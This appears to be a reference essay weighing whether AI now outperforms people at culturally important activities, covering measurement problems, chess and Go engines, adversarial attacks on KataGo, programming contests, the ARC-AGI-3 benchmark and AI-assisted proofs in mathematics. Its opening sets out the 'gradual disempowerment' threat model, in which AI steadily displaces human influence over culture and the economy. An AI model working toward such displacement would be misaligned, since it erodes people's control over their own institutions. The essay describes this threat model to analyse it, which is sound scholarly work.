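# Whether AI Now Outperforms Humans in Every Culturally Important Activity

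## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things for which people use their minds. For most of the field's history, each successful system did one job, such as playing chess or Go. The large language models of the 2020s learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, and a single model can write, translate, converse, program and do mathematics. Some writers now hold that AI has gone from doing a few narrow tasks to competing with people in everything a culture values, from games and music to professional work and even worship. Versions of this claim differ a lot in strength, and evidence that settles one often has no bearing on another.

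### Where the claim comes from

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the broadest version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without machines suddenly seizing power. They write that earlier technology either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, but that AI could take over more complex work as well. In culture, which they define to include beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media, they write that AI has "the potential to not only complement, but gradually replace human cognition" in every role that human cognition plays.

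The claim is only about AI's "potential." The same authors granted that AIs "cannot yet always outperform the best humans on raw quality" when they make stories, songs, pictures, memes and analysis. People were adopting AI anyway, because it was cheap and could tailor its output to each user.

Their argument also doesn't require AI to be better than humans. In their view, harmful beliefs and customs have always had a rough natural limit, because a community they ruined would lose out to other communities and the customs would disappear with it. That limit weakens once machines make and spread culture, which they could do by being merely cheap, patient and good enough. AI could therefore displace people without outperforming them, and figures on how many people use AI are mainly evidence about displacement.

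The computer scientist Martin Monperrus makes a stronger claim about the present. In a 2026 blog post, he writes that AI is already superhuman at most digital tasks. John Koza, who worked on genetic programming (a method that breeds computer programs by variation and selection), coined "human-competitive" for a result at least as good as a human expert could produce. Monperrus considers the term obsolete and asks instead which tasks leave a human "AI-competitive". His candidates include skimming a long report for the one paragraph that matters, where a person may still cost less than a machine that reads every line. He gives few measurements, and his examples vary in strength. Language models do write legal briefs, for instance, but this doesn't show that they write better ones than lawyers do. His claim is also limited to most digital tasks, which is much narrower than every culturally important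 activity.

Koza's term, "human-competitive," came with rules for judging it. Since 2004, an annual competition called the Humies has awarded prizes for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation, which includes genetic programming. According to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, the judges used eight criteria until 2026, and an entry could meet several of them by being "equal to or better than" earlier human work, or by competing well in a contest without necessarily winning. Under the four criteria that remain, a result must be patentable today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem, or win a regulated competition against people or the programs they write.

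So the bar has risen from parity, where AI does as well as a stated group of people on a stated measure, towards reliably doing better than them. The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 also sets an "arms length" standard, which gives no weight to the opinions of entrants, their institutions or their close associates. These rules accept a single result if others could reproduce it, but a claim about a whole activity requires the system to keep doing as well on further problems.

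### The dispute over human-level intelligence

A related dispute is whether AI has human-level general intelligence. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models already do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and for depth within each. Their lowest tier of evidence is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work, and the superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four hold that the best models meet the lower two. They do not require a body, nor do they require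 perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either.

If the comment is right, a language model is generally intelligent in the way that a single person is, and a single person is bad at most things. Someone could accept all of it and still think that the best novelists, surgeons and goalkeepers are well ahead of AI.

The replies also focus mostly on intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci argues that this explains its behaviour well enough without any appeal to understanding. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add that very different processes can produce similar outputs. Pigeons learned to pick out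 photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. The three writers also doubt that high test scores carry over to new situations.

Vannacci's objection is largely irrelevant to the question of who performs better, since a reader can compare two stories without considering how each was written. The doubt about new situations still applies, because an AI that writes one good story but fails when the request changes slightly has not reliably outperformed anyone.

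Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, reject such comparisons as a "category error". They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist or artist works alone, and tests that set a machine against one isolated person leave out the shared language, institutions and cooperation behind that person's work. The premise is good, but the conclusion seems to me too strong. One can still ask whether a model writes a better song than a given songwriter, though a better song would not show that the model had outperformed the musical tradition on which both draw. Their argument has more force for activities that consist of taking part with other people, as worship often does.

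### Activities, people and systems

Testing the claim requires deciding which activities count as culturally important, which people AI has to outperform, whether a single system has to do it all, and how to measure performance.

Listing the culturally important activities is hard because "culture" has no settled definition. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) recounts that the word first meant the way of life of a particular people and has since come to include values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Some scholars treat culture as the sum total of collective human experience, and others think it impossible to measure. Nobody could finish checking the claim under the widest definition, but a definition limited to the fine arts would leave out most of what people do with one another. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and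 Holtzman, 2026) points out that people use their intelligence outside work to tell jokes, bond with friends, denounce enemies, dress expressively and make things for fun. A workable list between these extremes would cover games, mathematics and science, fiction and poetry, music, pictures and film, conversation, translation, professional work, sport and worship.

Even when the activities are listed, each can involve several roles. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), which builds on work by Kulveit and colleagues, separates producing cultural works, selecting which of them reach an audience, and taking part as someone's conversation partner. An experiment that compares finished stories covers only production. It does not compare AI with an editor choosing among manuscripts or a friend discussing the book.

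The word "every" makes the claim easy to refute, because a single activity on the list at which the best people still reliably do better than any AI would make it false. That exception would not refute a claim about "most" activities, which requires only more than half. An activity that nobody has tested leaves "every" unproven but does not refute it. Whether AI outperforms people at "most" activities also depends on how one divides the list, since counting ten genres of music separately turns one result into ten.

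That is a reason to fix the list before looking at the results. Fixing it also guards against dropping skills to suit a view of AI. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in *Scientific American*, recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's observation that once a machine acquires a skill, people downgrade it to something merely mechanical. Enthusiasts can do the reverse and strike off whatever AI does badly as unimportant.

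The answer can also depend entirely on the reference group, the people with whom the AI is compared. They might be average people, trained professionals or the best in the world. Most adults have never composed a string quartet, so a machine could outdo the average adult at composing without being good at it. Yet *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that a surprising number of tests of "human-like" AI include no human data, and that people often disagree with the answers the tests mark as correct.

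*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking artificial general intelligence, would compare AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Both would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and the result would be the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues concede that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. This is a serious gap for culture, since a thousand representative adults may well not include one professional novelist.

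Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to cover the extremes with a logarithmic scale. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed at a task, its difficulty level is

*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. The authors fit the base separately for each ability, so that a given level should mean the same rarity in reasoning as in knowledge. A system can then be above typical people and below the best, and the scale shows both. The difficulty is that nobody has tested the whole world. Romero and colleagues take results from school tests and similar sources and ask a language model to extrapolate to everyone else. They checked the method on subgroups with known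 results and found low errors for its best versions, but the human yardstick still rests partly on an AI's estimate.

Which group of people AI should be compared with probably depends on the activity. A listener can play a recording by the world's best singer as easily as one by an average singer, so a musical AI competes with the best. But someone who wants to talk at two in the morning can choose only between a chatbot and the people who are awake.

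The comparison also depends on whether the people may use AI themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that contests between solo AI and solo humans steer developers towards replacing people. It proposes judging AI mainly by how well people perform when working with it, while keeping tests of AI alone because those answer a different question. Two of its four authors, Kulveit and Douglas, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a Cambridge summary of an article in *Science*, describes a similar proposal to stop treating progress as one ladder towards "superhuman" intelligence. Both proposals concern what researchers ought to measure and don't settle whether AI now outperforms people. They do show that comparing AI with unaided people is a choice, since a professional with an AI assistant is a different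 and possibly much stronger opponent.

"AI" in this claim could mean one general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, or a collection of specialised systems that each do one job. The claim is much stronger if a single system must outperform people at every activity, which no human has ever done, than if a different system can do so for each activity. The weaker version is enough for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because an illustrator who loses work to a program is displaced whether or not that program can also play chess.

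In practice, the two kinds have become harder to tell apart. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its tools, so a general model that calls a chess engine would get credit for the engine's moves. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Five ways to measure

Contests are the clearest measure because both sides play by the same rules and the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's taste or the developer's opinion. But few cultural activities are scored. The result also depends on the rules, since changing the time limit, the permitted tools or the amount of computing power can turn a loss into a win. And a win is evidence only about that contest. Winning a timed debating tournament, for example, is quite different from talking a neighbour out of a bad idea.

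Where an activity has no score, researchers can run a blind comparison, in which judges see work by people and by AI without knowing which is which. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judges choose the AI's work, and 50% is parity. The result depends on what is compared and on who judges, since casual readers and literary editors may want different things. A good paragraph is weak evidence that its author could sustain a novel, and it is unfair to compare an AI's best attempt out of fifty with a person's only attempt. Hiding the author also removes information that audiences may care about for good reason, such as whether an elegy was written by a widow or a stranger.

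Grading against a professional standard suits work that a client has to use. An expert checks whether a translation, a diagnosis or a contract would be acceptable in professional practice. This shows whether the work meets the standard, but much less about how far the best people exceed it. Average grades can also hide rare disastrous errors, which matter more in medicine than in advertising. The test format may also favour the AI, as critics say of written tests of empathy.

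Sales and audience figures are useful because they reflect how people spend their own money and time. But a large audience doesn't prove quality if people take up AI work because it is cheap and personal, a possibility that *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes. Sahoo proposes tracking the share of widely consumed works, weighted by the attention they receive, that humans primarily made. A fall in that share would be good evidence of displacement, but it wouldn't show whether the works had got better. Kommers and Holtzman see a more basic problem, which is that researchers assess both the benefits and the harms of AI's intelligence but almost exclusively the harms of its cultural output. Researchers have no agreed account of what would make an AI's story good for its readers.

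A final question is whether people want AI to do the activity at all. Part of the answer is the label effect, the change in people's rating of a work when they learn whether a person or an AI made it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built an experimental market that separates this effect from quality. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, some participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent and others bought them. The experimenters could compare these games with ones that an AI designed on its own, and could separately test whether buyers would pay more when told that a human designed the game.

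A preference for human work is not evidence that the AI's work is worse, though it may mean that people continue to do the activity. Where human presence is much of the point, as in a footrace or a confession, a machine that performs the same actions is arguably doing a different activity. Preferences can also change with habit, and people may not buy what they say they prefer in a survey.

### Benchmarks and the abilities they are meant to test

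Much of the published evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In 2024 *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, based on benchmarks for abilities such as reading comprehension and image classification. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability.

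She gave four reasons. The questions and answers may have been in the training data. The system may have seen similar questions and learned patterns that fit them. It may have found a shortcut, like the program that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but relied partly on the rulers that doctors tend to place beside malignant growths. And a score may not predict real-world performance as it does for people. A person who passes a medical licensing exam has usually learned a good deal that the exam doesn't test, and we can't assume the same of a machine.

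Mitchell has since backed the objection with experiments, which she describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. She and Martha Lewis took letter puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rewrote them with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did substantially worse. In another study, her group gave people and AI models, including OpenAI's o3, visual puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside, and asked for both the answer and the underlying rule. When they got the answer right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. Those models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers can still use the same method on newer models, changing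 a test in a way that shouldn't matter and checking whether performance changes.

The main reply is that newer tests use real work. Burnell and colleagues, who are themselves proposing a set of benchmarks, write that benchmarks are no substitute for trying a system on the actual job from start to finish. If an AI is given the kind of assignment clients pay professionals to do, and professionals grade the result, much less has to be inferred about how well it can do the job. Using unsolved problems also helps, because there is no published answer for a model to have memorised. In a chess match the test is the activity itself, so Mitchell's objection hardly applies.

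It still applies where a test stands in for something else, as a questionnaire might for comforting a friend. It also partly applies to tests that use real work, because they tend to favour jobs that fit in a file with clear instructions, while a good part of most professions is finding out what the client wants.

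## Chess, Go and programming contests

Board games are the easiest activities on the list to judge, and they are also where machines passed the best people earliest.

### Chess and the size of the gap

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier. Deep Blue could only play chess. Engineers and chess masters wrote the rules it used to evaluate positions, and its custom chips searched some 200 million positions a second.

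That margin was narrow, and today's is not. Chess ranks its players with the Elo system, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. If player A has the rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The best engines, such as the free program Stockfish, stand at roughly 3,600 on the lists where engines play one another. A strong world champion stands at about 2,800. The gap of 800 points makes the exponent −2, so the engine's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The champion can expect one point from 101 games, which might mean two draws and 99 losses. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014, the highest official rating anyone has reached, would raise the human share only to 1.6%. Deep Blue's result, put through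 the same formula backwards, corresponds to a gap of just 58 points.

These figures are rounded, and engines and people rarely play each other in rated games, so their ratings come from separate pools and may not be comparable. But an error of 100 points in either direction would still leave the champion's expected share between about 0.6% and 1.7%. Many people still play and watch human chess, though no longer to find out whether a person or an engine plays best.

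### Go and self-play

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The game has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and nobody had written good rules for evaluating one, so Deep Blue's approach did not work for Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the era, by four games to one. Lee won only the fourth game. According to Fortune (2016), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo's loss would help the team find weaknesses in the program. A year later AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie 3–0.

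AlphaGo began with records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dispensed with the human games. KataGo, the leading Go program that anyone can download, learns in much the same way, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe in some detail:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any board position it produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
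2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It follows the more probable lines of play, uses the network to value the positions they lead to, and spends more of its effort on the lines that look good. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the rules settle who won.
4. Training then adjusts the network, so that its move probabilities come closer to what the search preferred and its estimate of winning comes closer to the actual result.
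5. The better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

In self-play, the opponent always matches the learner's strength, so the games stay instructive from random play to beyond the human level. KataGo's network plays Go about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe without search, and is far stronger than any human when search is added. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how related methods beat champion poker players in 2017 and later beat professionals at six-player tables.

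The method needs a set of rules and a clear result, as in chess and Go. A short story has neither, so success at Go in 2016 was a poor guide to when machines would write well.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of the current gap between humans and AI in Go. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo and began each with two extra stones on the board, a head start of about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4½ points and won the third by 11½.

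This was a very good result for a human. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the final game, cites Korean press reports that KataGo had crushed professionals at the same handicap and that few people expected Shin to win the match. Shin won by playing safe. In the second game he chose a long standard sequence in the corner, which left KataGo less open board to catch up in, and then protected his lead. But he started with a 17-point advantage, so this was not a match between equals.

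### How weaker players beat a superhuman program

Elo gives each player a single number, which works only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. Wang and colleagues found an exception.

Researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It used the same kind of network and search, but it trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo rather than itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

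The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind. The researchers then forbade such passes and trained a second attacker, which exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

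Search in these tests is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. Ordinary amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle that no set of Elo ratings can represent.

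People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since used the same kind of attack on several other leading programs.

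KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which had been trained further by then. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and the defender trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the blind spot came from the way KataGo builds up its view of the board from small patches. Newly trained attackers beat all three.

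| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
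| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder to find, and one attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two kinds of network and also reduced the attack's success considerably, although Tseng and colleagues describe that hybrid as still vulnerable. A fixed attack is easy to defend against, but the attacker can adapt, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. A human beginner can learn to avoid all of them from a short explanation.

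A Go program can therefore be better than humans on average without always being better. Its average reflects its usual opponents, who try to play good Go. To always be better, it would also have to beat someone who has spent months looking for the one thing it gets wrong. Self-play probably does little to remove such a flaw, because a copy of the program has the same flaw and never exploits it.

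AI seems to have passed the best human Go players in ordinary competition. It is less clear whether it has passed opponents who know its weaknesses, since the networks in these tests date from May 2024 or earlier. This distinction matters more outside games. A lost ring of stones in a KataGo game hurts nobody, but people will look for similar weaknesses in programs that handle money or medical records, where failures can do harm.

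### Programming contests

Programming contests are nearly as easy to judge as board games, because a computer runs each entry against hidden tests. Unlike in board games, the problems are new each time and the best entrants have been general models.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI used general-purpose reasoning models that it had not trained specially for the contest, much as AI companies have done at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

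This was a win over the world's best student teams, who are strong competitors but not the strongest, since the best professional programmers are mostly too old to enter. Both sides had the same amount of time but not the same computing power, because a company can run many attempts in parallel while three students share a keyboard. That difference matters a lot when comparing how efficiently they think, but less to someone who just wants the problem solved.

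The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan, include a contest in which entrants write programs for a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. The judges rank the programs by how good their answers are. In July 2025 the invited finalists had ten hours. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, about 9.5% ahead of an OpenAI model that finished second. The result drew attention as a human victory, but the model beat all the other finalists.

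In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat more than 800 people to win one of AtCoder's regular four-hour optimisation contests. The field was larger than in the finals but less selective, and one win doesn't show that a system wins reliably. But the models of late 2026 are much stronger than the AI entries in either contest, so Dębiak's victory is weak evidence that any human is still ahead.

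### Games the system has never seen

KataGo played millions of games of Go before it played a professional. A person can make sense of an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, and for a long time this difference was a good reason to doubt that winning at chess and Go had much to do with general intelligence. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark designed to test whether AI can make sense of unfamiliar games.

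The foundation set up a small studio to invent the games. Each takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on concepts such as shape, containment, gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier. The designers aimed for games a person could finish within about 20 minutes.

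Finishing is not enough for a good score. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people do on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Only actions in the game count, not thinking. Each level is weighted by its number, so level three counts three times as much as level one. In a game with six levels, an AI that completes the first three in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. If it needed twice as many actions on each of them, it scores 7%. Using fewer actions than people on one level can make up for using more on another, but not for leaving levels unfinished.

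In the foundation's tests, people could solve every game, though a person picked at random might not solve them all. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

By November, scores had changed a great deal, at least on the games that anyone can download. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists a score of 36.1 for a system built on Claude Opus 4.6, 95.5 for one built on Claude Opus 5, 99.99 for GPT-5.5 and 100 for an Nvidia system that used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The last three scores are at or near human efficiency.

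All the near-perfect scores come from the benchmark's 25 public games, which developers can study for as long as they like. *Schema* (2026), which presents another system for exploring unknown games, explains that the benchmark also has 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run and 55 private ones for a competition. Developers' access to the public games is a serious concern because the foundation believes that leading models had already absorbed its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the benchmark.

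Scores are much lower on the hidden competition games. Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, reached 16.53, compared with 1.21 for the first winner of an interim prize. But the competition requires openly available models that run on a single graphics processor, within nine hours and without internet access, which excludes the strongest models. The high scores therefore come from strong models on public games and the low ones from small models on hidden games, and neither measures how well strong models play hidden games.

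Sarbloh played both sets, which allows a partial comparison. It scored 59.4% and 63.5% in two runs through the public games, against 16.53 on the hidden ones. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliarity, but some surely comes from other differences, because the hidden set is more than twice as large with the same nine-hour limit, and the two scores weight the levels differently.

Banwait also reasonably questions what the early scores measured. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. Given the board as a table of 4,096 numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture, it finished the level in 12 to 24. With a description of the objects and permission to write small programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial on one easy level, so the exact counts don't mean much. But people see the games as pictures,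 and they might also do poorly if they had to play from a table of numbers.

Together, the results make it hard to argue that AI cannot work out an unfamiliar game. They don't yet show that the best models match people on games that nobody could have prepared them for. Showing that would require running the strongest models on the hidden games.

### What players have learned from machines

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, while Go teachers had always told students to play it on the third or fourth. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that some players thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

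In the corners of the board, Go players use standard sequences that people refined over many centuries. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered these sequences during 40 days of self-play, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study and play the new ones. In poker, Libratus, the program that won in 2017, similarly made unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

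Silver is hardly neutral, but there is independent evidence. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found people have become significantly better at Go since AlphaGo, and that chess grandmasters could apply ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. It also cites other research that found the changes in Go openings look less revolutionary when compared with the game's longer history.

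Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether people keep passing on such a lesson after the machines they learned it from are gone. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach links worth 400 points. The researchers formed 30 groups of five generations each, and players in every generation after the first could watch and copy players from the one before. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines trained on the task.

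Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the best strategy. People learned it in all 15 groups that had started with machines, and in 9 of those groups it survived in every later generation, long after the machines had gone. Between 30% and 50% of the participants in those later generations could also explain the strategy in words, so they weren't just copying moves.

The task made this fairly easy, because the strategy fits in a sentence and everyone could see that it earned more. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a discovery lasts among people only if they can learn it and can tell that it is better. Much of KataGo's strength is probably beyond what people can learn. Professionals have learned its openings, but according to the report of Shin's second game, when the program starts a fight, its opponent has to assume that it has already found the answer. Even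 with two extra stones, the best human player planned to avoid fighting.

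## Mathematics, science and philosophy

Whether a proof is correct, like who wins a game of Go, doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Each step must follow from the ones before it. In 2026, AI matched the best school pupils in competition and proved theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in one case since 1859.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school pupils, who write full proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their AI systems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). AI therefore tied with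 the top 1% of a very strong field of teenagers. The contest can't show whether AI is better than those seven, because nobody can score more than full marks.

Olympiad problems also have fairly short solutions, because the people who set them must have one ready. An open problem may not have a short solution, and a mathematician can spend years trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false.

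AI had begun to solve well-known open problems even before the July Olympiad. Williams (2026) describes the sequence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop". The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

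### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and li(*x*) overestimates this count by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error always stays comparably small.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

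ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. The hypothesis, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, is that all the other zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, it follows that

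|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8π

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For a trillion, this allows an error of at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the same statement for a family of related functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

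*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians settled long ago, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a repeated zero at every point one wants to count, as *x*² does at *x* = 0. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so there can't be too many points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, which had kept the argument from carrying over to the original hypothesis.

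Alpöge had two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new, and worked out the corresponding setting for whole numbers. He and Claude then looked to chains of theta lifts for a substitute for repeated zeros. Theta lifts are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and each lift replaces one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand for the first million numbers. Alpöge singles this out from dozens of such moments as the one that will astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. He writes that he chose the direction and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so the proof was joint, but the AI apparently did most of the later work.

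### How Lean checked it

Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Many people had announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis before, almost all of them wrong, and no referee could read this one. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, which volunteers finished within about a day:

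1. They confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that number theorists had vetted before anyone had a proof.
2. They compiled the code. Dozens of people did this and obtained the same proof file.
3. They confirmed that the code proved that statement and not a subtly different one with the same name. Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version.
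4. They ran the proof through several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages.

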